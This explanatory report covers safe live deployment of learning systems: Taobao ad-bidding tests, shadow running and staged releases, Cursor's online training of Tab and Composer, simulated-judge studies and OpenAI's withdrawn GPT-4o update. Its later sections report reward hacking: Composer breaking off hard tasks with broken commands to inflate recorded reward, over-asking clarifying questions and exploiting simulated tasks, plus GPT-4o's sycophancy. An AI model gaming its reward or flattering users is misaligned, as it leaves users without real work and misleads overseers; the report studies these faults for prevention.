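Mou and colleagues derive the smoothness from assumptions about the auction, mainly that the number of advertising spaces won is at most a constant times the bid. As stated, this assumption allows sudden jumps. If ten spaces all cost 5 units, a bid of 4.99 wins none and a bid of 5 wins all ten, yet the number won never exceeds twice the bid. The limit is therefore only as reliable as the value of L, which an operator would have to check against real auctions.

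Learning alternates between two stages. The agent first explores within the permitted range, favouring bids with high values under its latest estimates. It then trains on the recorded results with a form of conservative Q-learning, the pessimistic method described earlier. An extra term keeps the shape of its value estimates close to the previous round's, which makes the results less dependent on chance. The range stays centred on the original trusted policy in every round, so repeated exploration doesn't increase the daily loss.

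The researchers collected data from 10,000 real advertisers and ran separate randomised tests:

| Real-world test | Advertisers | Change in value won |
|---|---|---|
| Exploration favouring promising bids, against the trusted policy | 1,300 | −1.83% |
| Exploration with plain random bids, against the trusted policy | 1,300 | −3.32% |
| First trained policy, against the standard method | 1,500 | +3.20% |
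| Fourth trained policy, against the standard method | 1,500 | +3.75% |

Both kinds of exploration stayed within the 5% limit. This is some of the best evidence that a system can explore on real traffic with a small, planned drop in performance.

The benefit of repeated rounds is less certain. The gain over the standard method rose slightly each time, but the gain reported against the original trusted policy fell from 3.21% for the first trained policy to 0.95% for the fourth. In another test, the researchers trained the policy from ten random starting points. Nine versions beat the standard method, by 0.31% to 3.01%, and one did worse by 0.53%. Differences of half a point between rounds could therefore be due to chance.

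### Shadow running and staged release

Before a new policy controls any traffic, an operator can run it in shadow mode. The new policy receives a copy of every live request and records what it would do, while the old policy makes the real decisions. The new policy's choices don't affect users, although the extra computing could slow the service.

Shadow running reveals faults that don't depend on the results of an action, such as crashes, slow decisions or a timeout in the wrong units. It also shows where and how often the two policies disagree. It can't show whether the new policy's choices are better, because the system doesn't carry them out. The new policy also encounters only the states that the old policy produces. For example, a new load balancer that would overload its servers is tested only on the short queues that the old one maintains.

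The next step is a staged release. The operator gives the new policy a small random share of traffic, compares its results with the old policy's over the same period, and increases the share if the results are good. If not, the operator returns all the traffic to the old policy. The early drop then affects only a few users, as with the 10% test group in the bandit example. Cursor also tests each new version of its coding model before release.

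The Taobao system shows why small live tests are useful. Mou and colleagues scored ten bidding policies in a simulator built from past auctions and then tested them on real traffic. The policy that ranked first in the simulator ranked ninth in the live test, where it did 2.5% worse than the policy it was compared with. Releasing it to all traffic would have lost the operator money. The best policy in the live test had ranked seventh in the simulator. Across all ten, policies with higher simulator scores tended to do worse on real traffic.

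Records of earlier randomised tests may be more reliable than a simulator because they contain real reactions. *Offline Policy Evaluation as a decision support tool for designing Adaptive Experiments* (2026) uses these records to decide whether to deploy a learning policy and which one to choose. It still recommends checking such decisions with controlled live experiments.

### What a small test can miss

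*Rare harms.* Suppose a new policy causes a serious failure in one request out of 10,000, and a service with a million requests a day tests it on 1% of them. The policy would cause about 100 failures a day after a full release, but the first day's test has a 37% chance of containing none. Three days of testing reduce that chance to 5%, but one or two failures may not stand out if the old policy also fails occasionally. If the new policy failed in one request out of a million, it would take 300 days of testing to reduce the chance of seeing no failures to 5%.

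A short test can miss slow effects. The longest comparison that Mou and colleagues describe lasted seven days, which is too short to detect customers who leave after a month of irritating advertisements. Laroche and colleagues point out that in farming or medicine, it can take several years to learn how well a treatment worked. An operator can measure slow effects by keeping a small group on the old policy long after release, but by then most users have already experienced them.

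A randomised test assumes that there is no interference between users, meaning that the way one group is treated doesn't affect the other. Mou and colleagues note that the bids of all advertisers determine market prices on Taobao, where about a million advertisers may be candidates for one ad space. If 1,500 of them bid more skilfully, prices hardly change, and part of their gain may come at the expense of rivals. If everyone adopted the same policy, the gain would probably be smaller.

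Interference can also hide a collapse. In the earlier example, servers that can handle 100 requests a second receive 90, and a faulty policy duplicates 20% of the requests it controls. The load rises to 90.2 when the policy controls 1% of the traffic and to 99 when it controls half, both below capacity. Above about 56%, the load exceeds capacity and the queues grow without limit. Comparing the two groups gives little warning, because both wait in the same queues. The comparison may even favour the faulty policy, since its users benefit from the duplicate requests while everyone shares the delay.

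Giving the new policy its own servers solves this problem. With 10% of the requests and 10% of the servers, it would receive 10.8 requests a second but could handle only 10, so the overload would appear at the first stage and affect only a tenth of users. Separating advertisers is harder, because they compete for the same customers.

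## Language-model products that learn from their users

The cycle of releasing a policy, recording its results and training the next one usually takes days or weeks. Cursor, which sells a code editor with built-in language models, has run this cycle several times a day. Cursor began with a model that completes code as a programmer types, and later applied a similar method to Composer, a coding agent that reads files, runs commands and edits projects.

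### Learning from accepted suggestions

Cursor's completion model, Tab, predicts the programmer's next change after every keystroke or cursor movement. If the model is confident enough, the editor shows the prediction, and the programmer can accept it by pressing the Tab key. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward:

- 0.75 if the programmer accepts the suggestion
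- −0.25 if the programmer rejects it
- 0 if the model suggests nothing

If a suggestion has a chance p of acceptance, showing it earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) on average, or p − 0.25, so the model earns the most by showing a suggestion only when p is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the suggestion's size, because a model can raise its acceptance rate by offering only short, obvious completions. GitHub recognised this risk with its assistant, Copilot, which it had originally optimised for acceptance. GitHub's *The road to better completions* describes adding other goals, such as the number of characters that users accept and keep.

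Cursor's Tab learns by a policy-gradient method, which makes well-rewarded suggestions more likely. Each update is valid only if it is calculated from suggestions made by the current model. Because each update changes the model slightly, Cursor has to release the new version to users to collect data for the next update. In 2025, each round took 1.5 to 2 hours, and Tab handled over 400 million requests a day.

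The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. These figures imply that users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and rejected far fewer. If the old model's acceptance rate was 30%, for example, rejections fell by about 30%. Jain doesn't explain how Cursor made the comparison or how performance changed as the model learned.

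The developers of RLinf, an open-source training system, tried to reproduce this loop. They modified a code-editor plug-in to record a suggestion as rejected if the user didn't accept it within 10 seconds. But they didn't have enough real users, so a language model scored the completions from 0 to 10 instead. Their paper, *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025), reports that a small model's average score rose from 4.5 to 6.9 on 1,000 test examples, above the 6.5 of a model about 20 times its size.

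The same language model supplied the training reward and the test scores, so some of the gain may reflect that model's scoring biases rather than better code. The team limited the size of each update and used a low learning rate to prevent collapse. They describe the improvement as steady. The result is evidence that the training method can work from a competent starting point, but it doesn't show how real programmers would have reacted.

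### Composer's five-hour cycle

Jackson and colleagues describe the live training of Composer as a repeating cycle:

1. **Serve a checkpoint.** A checkpoint is a saved version of the model. Cursor puts the current one into service.
2. **Collect reactions.** The editor records what users do with the model's work, such as keeping an edit or sending an unhappy reply. Each cycle uses billions of tokens, the word fragments that language models process.
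3. **Calculate rewards and update the weights.** Cursor converts the reactions into rewards and adjusts all the model's weights.
4. **Test for regressions.** The new checkpoint runs on a set of tests to make sure it hasn't become significantly worse.
5. **Release it.** If the results are good, the checkpoint goes into service and the cycle starts again.

The cycle takes about five hours. One of the tests, CursorBench, uses tasks from the coding sessions of Cursor's own engineers. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives a median of 181 changed lines per task, compared with 7 to 10 in two popular public benchmarks. The requests are also shorter and vaguer, as real requests often are.

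A short cycle keeps the training data close to the current model's behaviour. Suppose Composer adds unwanted comments to half of its edits, and an update reduces this to a tenth. The old records still show comments in half of the edits, so training on them again pushes the model just as hard in the same direction, and it may stop writing comments that users want. Jackson and colleagues warn that old data increases the risk of such overcorrection. Reweighting the old records could help in principle, but the weights become unreliable over long sequences of decisions, and a coding session can contain hundreds of commands.

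The batches have to be large because users' reactions are noisy. In simulated training, Composer attempts the same problem several times, so the training process can compare its attempts. A real user usually sees only one reply. If the user is unhappy, the reply may have been bad, but the task may also have been unusually hard or the request unclear. Differences in the difficulty of tasks and the clarity of requests average out only over many users.

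The company tested the result on Composer 1.5 with users of Auto, a setting in which Cursor chooses the model. It reports these changes from a randomised comparison:

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Edits that stay in the user's code | +2.28% |
| Dissatisfied follow-up messages | −3.13% |
| Delay | −10.3% |

These are Cursor's own figures, and Jackson and colleagues don't give the number of users, the length of the test or the margins of error. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* gives more detail about the release of a language model that helps interpret searches for games at the games company Roblox. The Roblox researchers (2026) ran the model in shadow mode for a week, then used one of its functions for a random 10% of traffic for four days. Game plays that began with a search were 0.34% higher per user than in another random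 10%, a statistically significant difference.

Confirming a small improvement takes a lot of data. Suppose 10% of conversations contain a dissatisfied message and the 3.13% reduction is relative, so the rate falls to about 9.7%. Each group would need more than 70,000 conversations for that difference to reach twice its standard error. A change one-tenth as large, which might be typical of a single update, would need more than 7 million. The regression tests in each cycle can therefore catch a badly broken checkpoint much more easily than a slight decline.

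Cursor's products changed in the second half of 2026. In July, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that SpaceXAI had released Grok 4.5, its first model since acquiring Cursor. Cursor and SpaceXAI trained it together on trillions of tokens of Cursor data, including records of how users work with agents. In August, Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* still described live training, with several releases a day, in one line. By November, the models menu on Cursor's *AI Coding Agent for Building Ambitious Software* listed Grok and not Composer. These sources do not establish whether Grok also learns through the five-hour cycle, so the published account of that cycle is best read as applying to Composer in early 2026.

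### Does performance drop at first?

Composer is already competent when live training starts, so its users don't face the random first decisions of an untrained agent. Cursor built Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5, an existing open model, first on code and then on simulated coding sessions with the same tools as the real product. Five hours of live data probably change the model only slightly, and the regression tests give Cursor a chance to stop a bad update before users see it.

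This doesn't rule out an early drop, since the pretrained agents in the robot simulations often got worse when online learning began. Cursor has not published how many checkpoints failed its tests, how far performance fell after any release, or whether particular users were worse off. Its randomised comparison measures the overall change between the two models, but not how performance changed in between. An average could also hide harm to a small group, such as the screen-reader users in the earlier example.

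In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied much smaller language models that didn't have to pass a test before release. Each model received 30 shopping requests a day in a simulated online store, and each night a judge selected attempts for it to learn from. The new version went into use the next morning. Kongsilp measured its performance on 50 separate tasks but didn't use the scores to block updates.

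The model scored about 13 out of 100 before learning, mainly because it rarely completed a purchase. With a judge that knew the true results, it reached 62 within a week. Kongsilp then tried a judge that read only the simulated customers' reactions, which included polite replies to failed attempts. Two of the five runs reached 55 and 57. The other three fell to between 0 and 3 after the first night and never recovered. In each of those three, the model had trained on one to three failed attempts because the customer had thanked it for trying.

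Those three runs collapsed in a single update, although their starting score was only 13, so they could not fall far. The first night mattered because the model had few examples to learn from. Across three versions of the judge, seven of 20 runs learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of those seven ended with scores of 3 or less. Large batches reduce this danger because one misread reaction then has little influence. A regression test would probably have caught the collapsed models before the next morning.

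A stricter judge, which counted a reaction only if it was a clear verdict on the result, worked better at first. Four of five runs scored between 53 and 60 after two weeks. By day 60, the same four had fallen to between 9 and 22, although very few of their lessons came from failures. The average loss was less than one point a night on a test of 50 tasks worth up to two points each, so an operator who compared each version only with the previous night's might have approved nearly every update. Comparing each version with the best earlier one would have revealed the decline.

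The late decline was even worse when the model judged its own attempts using the customer's comments. In five year-long runs, the average score peaked at about 52 around the sixth day, so an operator who watched only the first week would have concluded that self-judging worked. The average was back to 15 by day 14 and ended the year at 5. A single run with the all-knowing judge ended at 61.

Kongsilp used models with 0.6 billion and 1.7 billion parameters, compared with about a trillion for the model behind Composer 2. The customers were simulated, most settings had only three to five runs, and the shopping model mainly learned to finish a purchase. The study therefore shows that learning from reactions can cause a collapse or a slow decline, but not how likely either is in a commercial product.

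### When the reward itself is faulty

Composer's developers found two ways the model could increase its reward without helping users. The first was to issue the broken commands mentioned earlier, which the training process discarded instead of penalising.

A simplified example shows how this fault improves the recorded results. Users give the model 100 easy tasks and 100 hard ones. It completes 90% of the easy tasks and 20% of the hard ones, earning 1 for each success and −1 for each failure. Now suppose it learns to issue a broken command on every hard task:

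| Behaviour | Tasks completed | Average recorded reward |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts every task | 110 | 0.10 |
| Breaks off hard tasks, and training discards them | 90 | 0.80 |
| Breaks off hard tasks, and training counts them as failures | 90 | −0.10 |

In the second row, users complete fewer tasks, but the recorded reward rises to eight times its previous value. An exploration budget calculated from this reward would grow, and a fallback that takes over when the reward falls would stay inactive. No constraint based only on the recorded reward can detect this fault, because the fault is in how the system records the reward. Cursor fixed the problem by treating broken commands as negative examples, as in the third row.

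The other fault led Composer to ask too many clarifying questions. Part of the reward depended on the edits the model made, so it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. It learned to ask a question when an edit looked risky. Such questions are useful when a request is unclear, but this reward gave the model no reason to stop asking, and the share of replies with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the decline through its monitoring and changed the reward.

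The simplified Tab reward also gives zero for doing nothing. This works as intended in Tab, because a programmer who gets no suggestion keeps typing. The same zero can be harmful in Composer, where a person who asks for an edit and gets an unnecessary question has lost time.

The edit rate was useful because it didn't depend on the reward calculation. An operator could also track the number of broken commands and the share of requests that end in finished work, and set a limit on each. These limits have to cover the behaviours that go wrong, which developers may not anticipate. During Composer 2's simulated training, for example, the team noticed the model leaving long passages of reasoning in code comments and sometimes using only the terminal, and then added rewards to correct these habits.

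Penalising a mistake doesn't always discourage it enough. Cursor found with Composer 2.5 that one failed command barely changes the final reward in a session with hundreds of commands. The developers added a hint at the point of the mistake and trained the model towards the choices it made when it could see the hint. The model also found ways to exploit its simulated tasks, and The Indian Express' *Cursor launches Composer 2.5 model for long-running AI coding tasks* (2026) quotes the company as saying that monitoring tools exposed these exploits. Faulty rewards can therefore occur in simulated training as well as live training.

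Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to keep cheating. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but a real user whose work is left unfinished is likely to complain. They treat each such case as a bug report that improves the reward. This is a fair argument for faults that users notice, provided that their complaints reach the developers. With the broken commands, the system discarded the examples that would have revealed the problem.

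Users can be satisfied even when an agent has made a mistake. Kongsilp tested this with simulated airline and shop customers who could not see whether the agent had changed their booking or order correctly. The judge accurately recognized when customers were thankful, but the agent had failed in 80% of the conversations the judge selected. After 30 days, the larger model's success rate had fallen from 23% to 4%. Similarly, a programmer may keep an edit that contains a hidden bug. Composer usually receives feedback within an hour, so a bug that appears the following week does not affect that reward.

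### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, shows how user approval can mislead both training and testing. The update made the model noticeably sycophantic, or too eager to please. The model flattered users, reinforced their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions.

OpenAI trained and tested this update before releasing it as a fixed version, so the model wasn't learning continuously from live conversations. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the training included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial by itself.

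An invented example shows how adding a useful reward can have this effect. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user ratings, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If ratings count for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Training then teaches the model to flatter, even though the honest answer still scores higher on the main reward.

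OpenAI's pre-release checks didn't stop the update. Its standard tests generally looked good, and users in a small randomised test seemed to like the model. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to trust the positive results. The randomised test relied partly on the same kind of ratings as the new reward, so it was poorly suited to detecting answers that pleased users too much.

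OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April and recognised the problem by Sunday. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The quick rollback limited the harm, but many people could have used the faulty version in those few days.

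OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when the randomised tests look good. It also plans to give testers' judgement more weight. These measures add evidence from outside the ratings, but they depend on people noticing a problem and managers acting on it. In April 2025 some testers had noticed a problem, and OpenAI released the update anyway.

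### Learning from what users write

A rating can mark an answer as bad without showing what a good one would have been. Users often supply that information in their follow-up messages, and *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) describes a method that uses them for training. The method compares the model's original answer with how the model would have answered after seeing the user's next message, and trains the model towards the latter. Applied to recorded conversations, it improved how well the model followed instructions without weakening its other abilities.

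A system at Tencent Cloud, described in *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026), learns from the code that programmers end up with. It treats each completion as a gap between the code before the cursor and the code after it. When the programmer moves on, the system takes whatever now fills the gap as the correct answer. Another language model shortens that answer to a single logical step, and further checks remove unsuitable examples.

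This reduces the need to explore. If Tab makes a bad suggestion, the rejection shows only that this suggestion was wrong. With Echo, the model also gets a usable answer, even if it never suggested anything similar. The acceptance rate rose from 25.7% to 35.7%, and performance kept improving as the data grew.

Dong and colleagues treat the final code as verified because programmers are responsible for their work. But programmers leave bugs in their code, and they may keep a mediocre suggestion because replacing it takes effort. The acceptance rate also has a weakness, because Echo trains the model to make suggestions short enough to check in seconds, and GitHub's experience suggests that programmers may accept short suggestions that don't save them much work.
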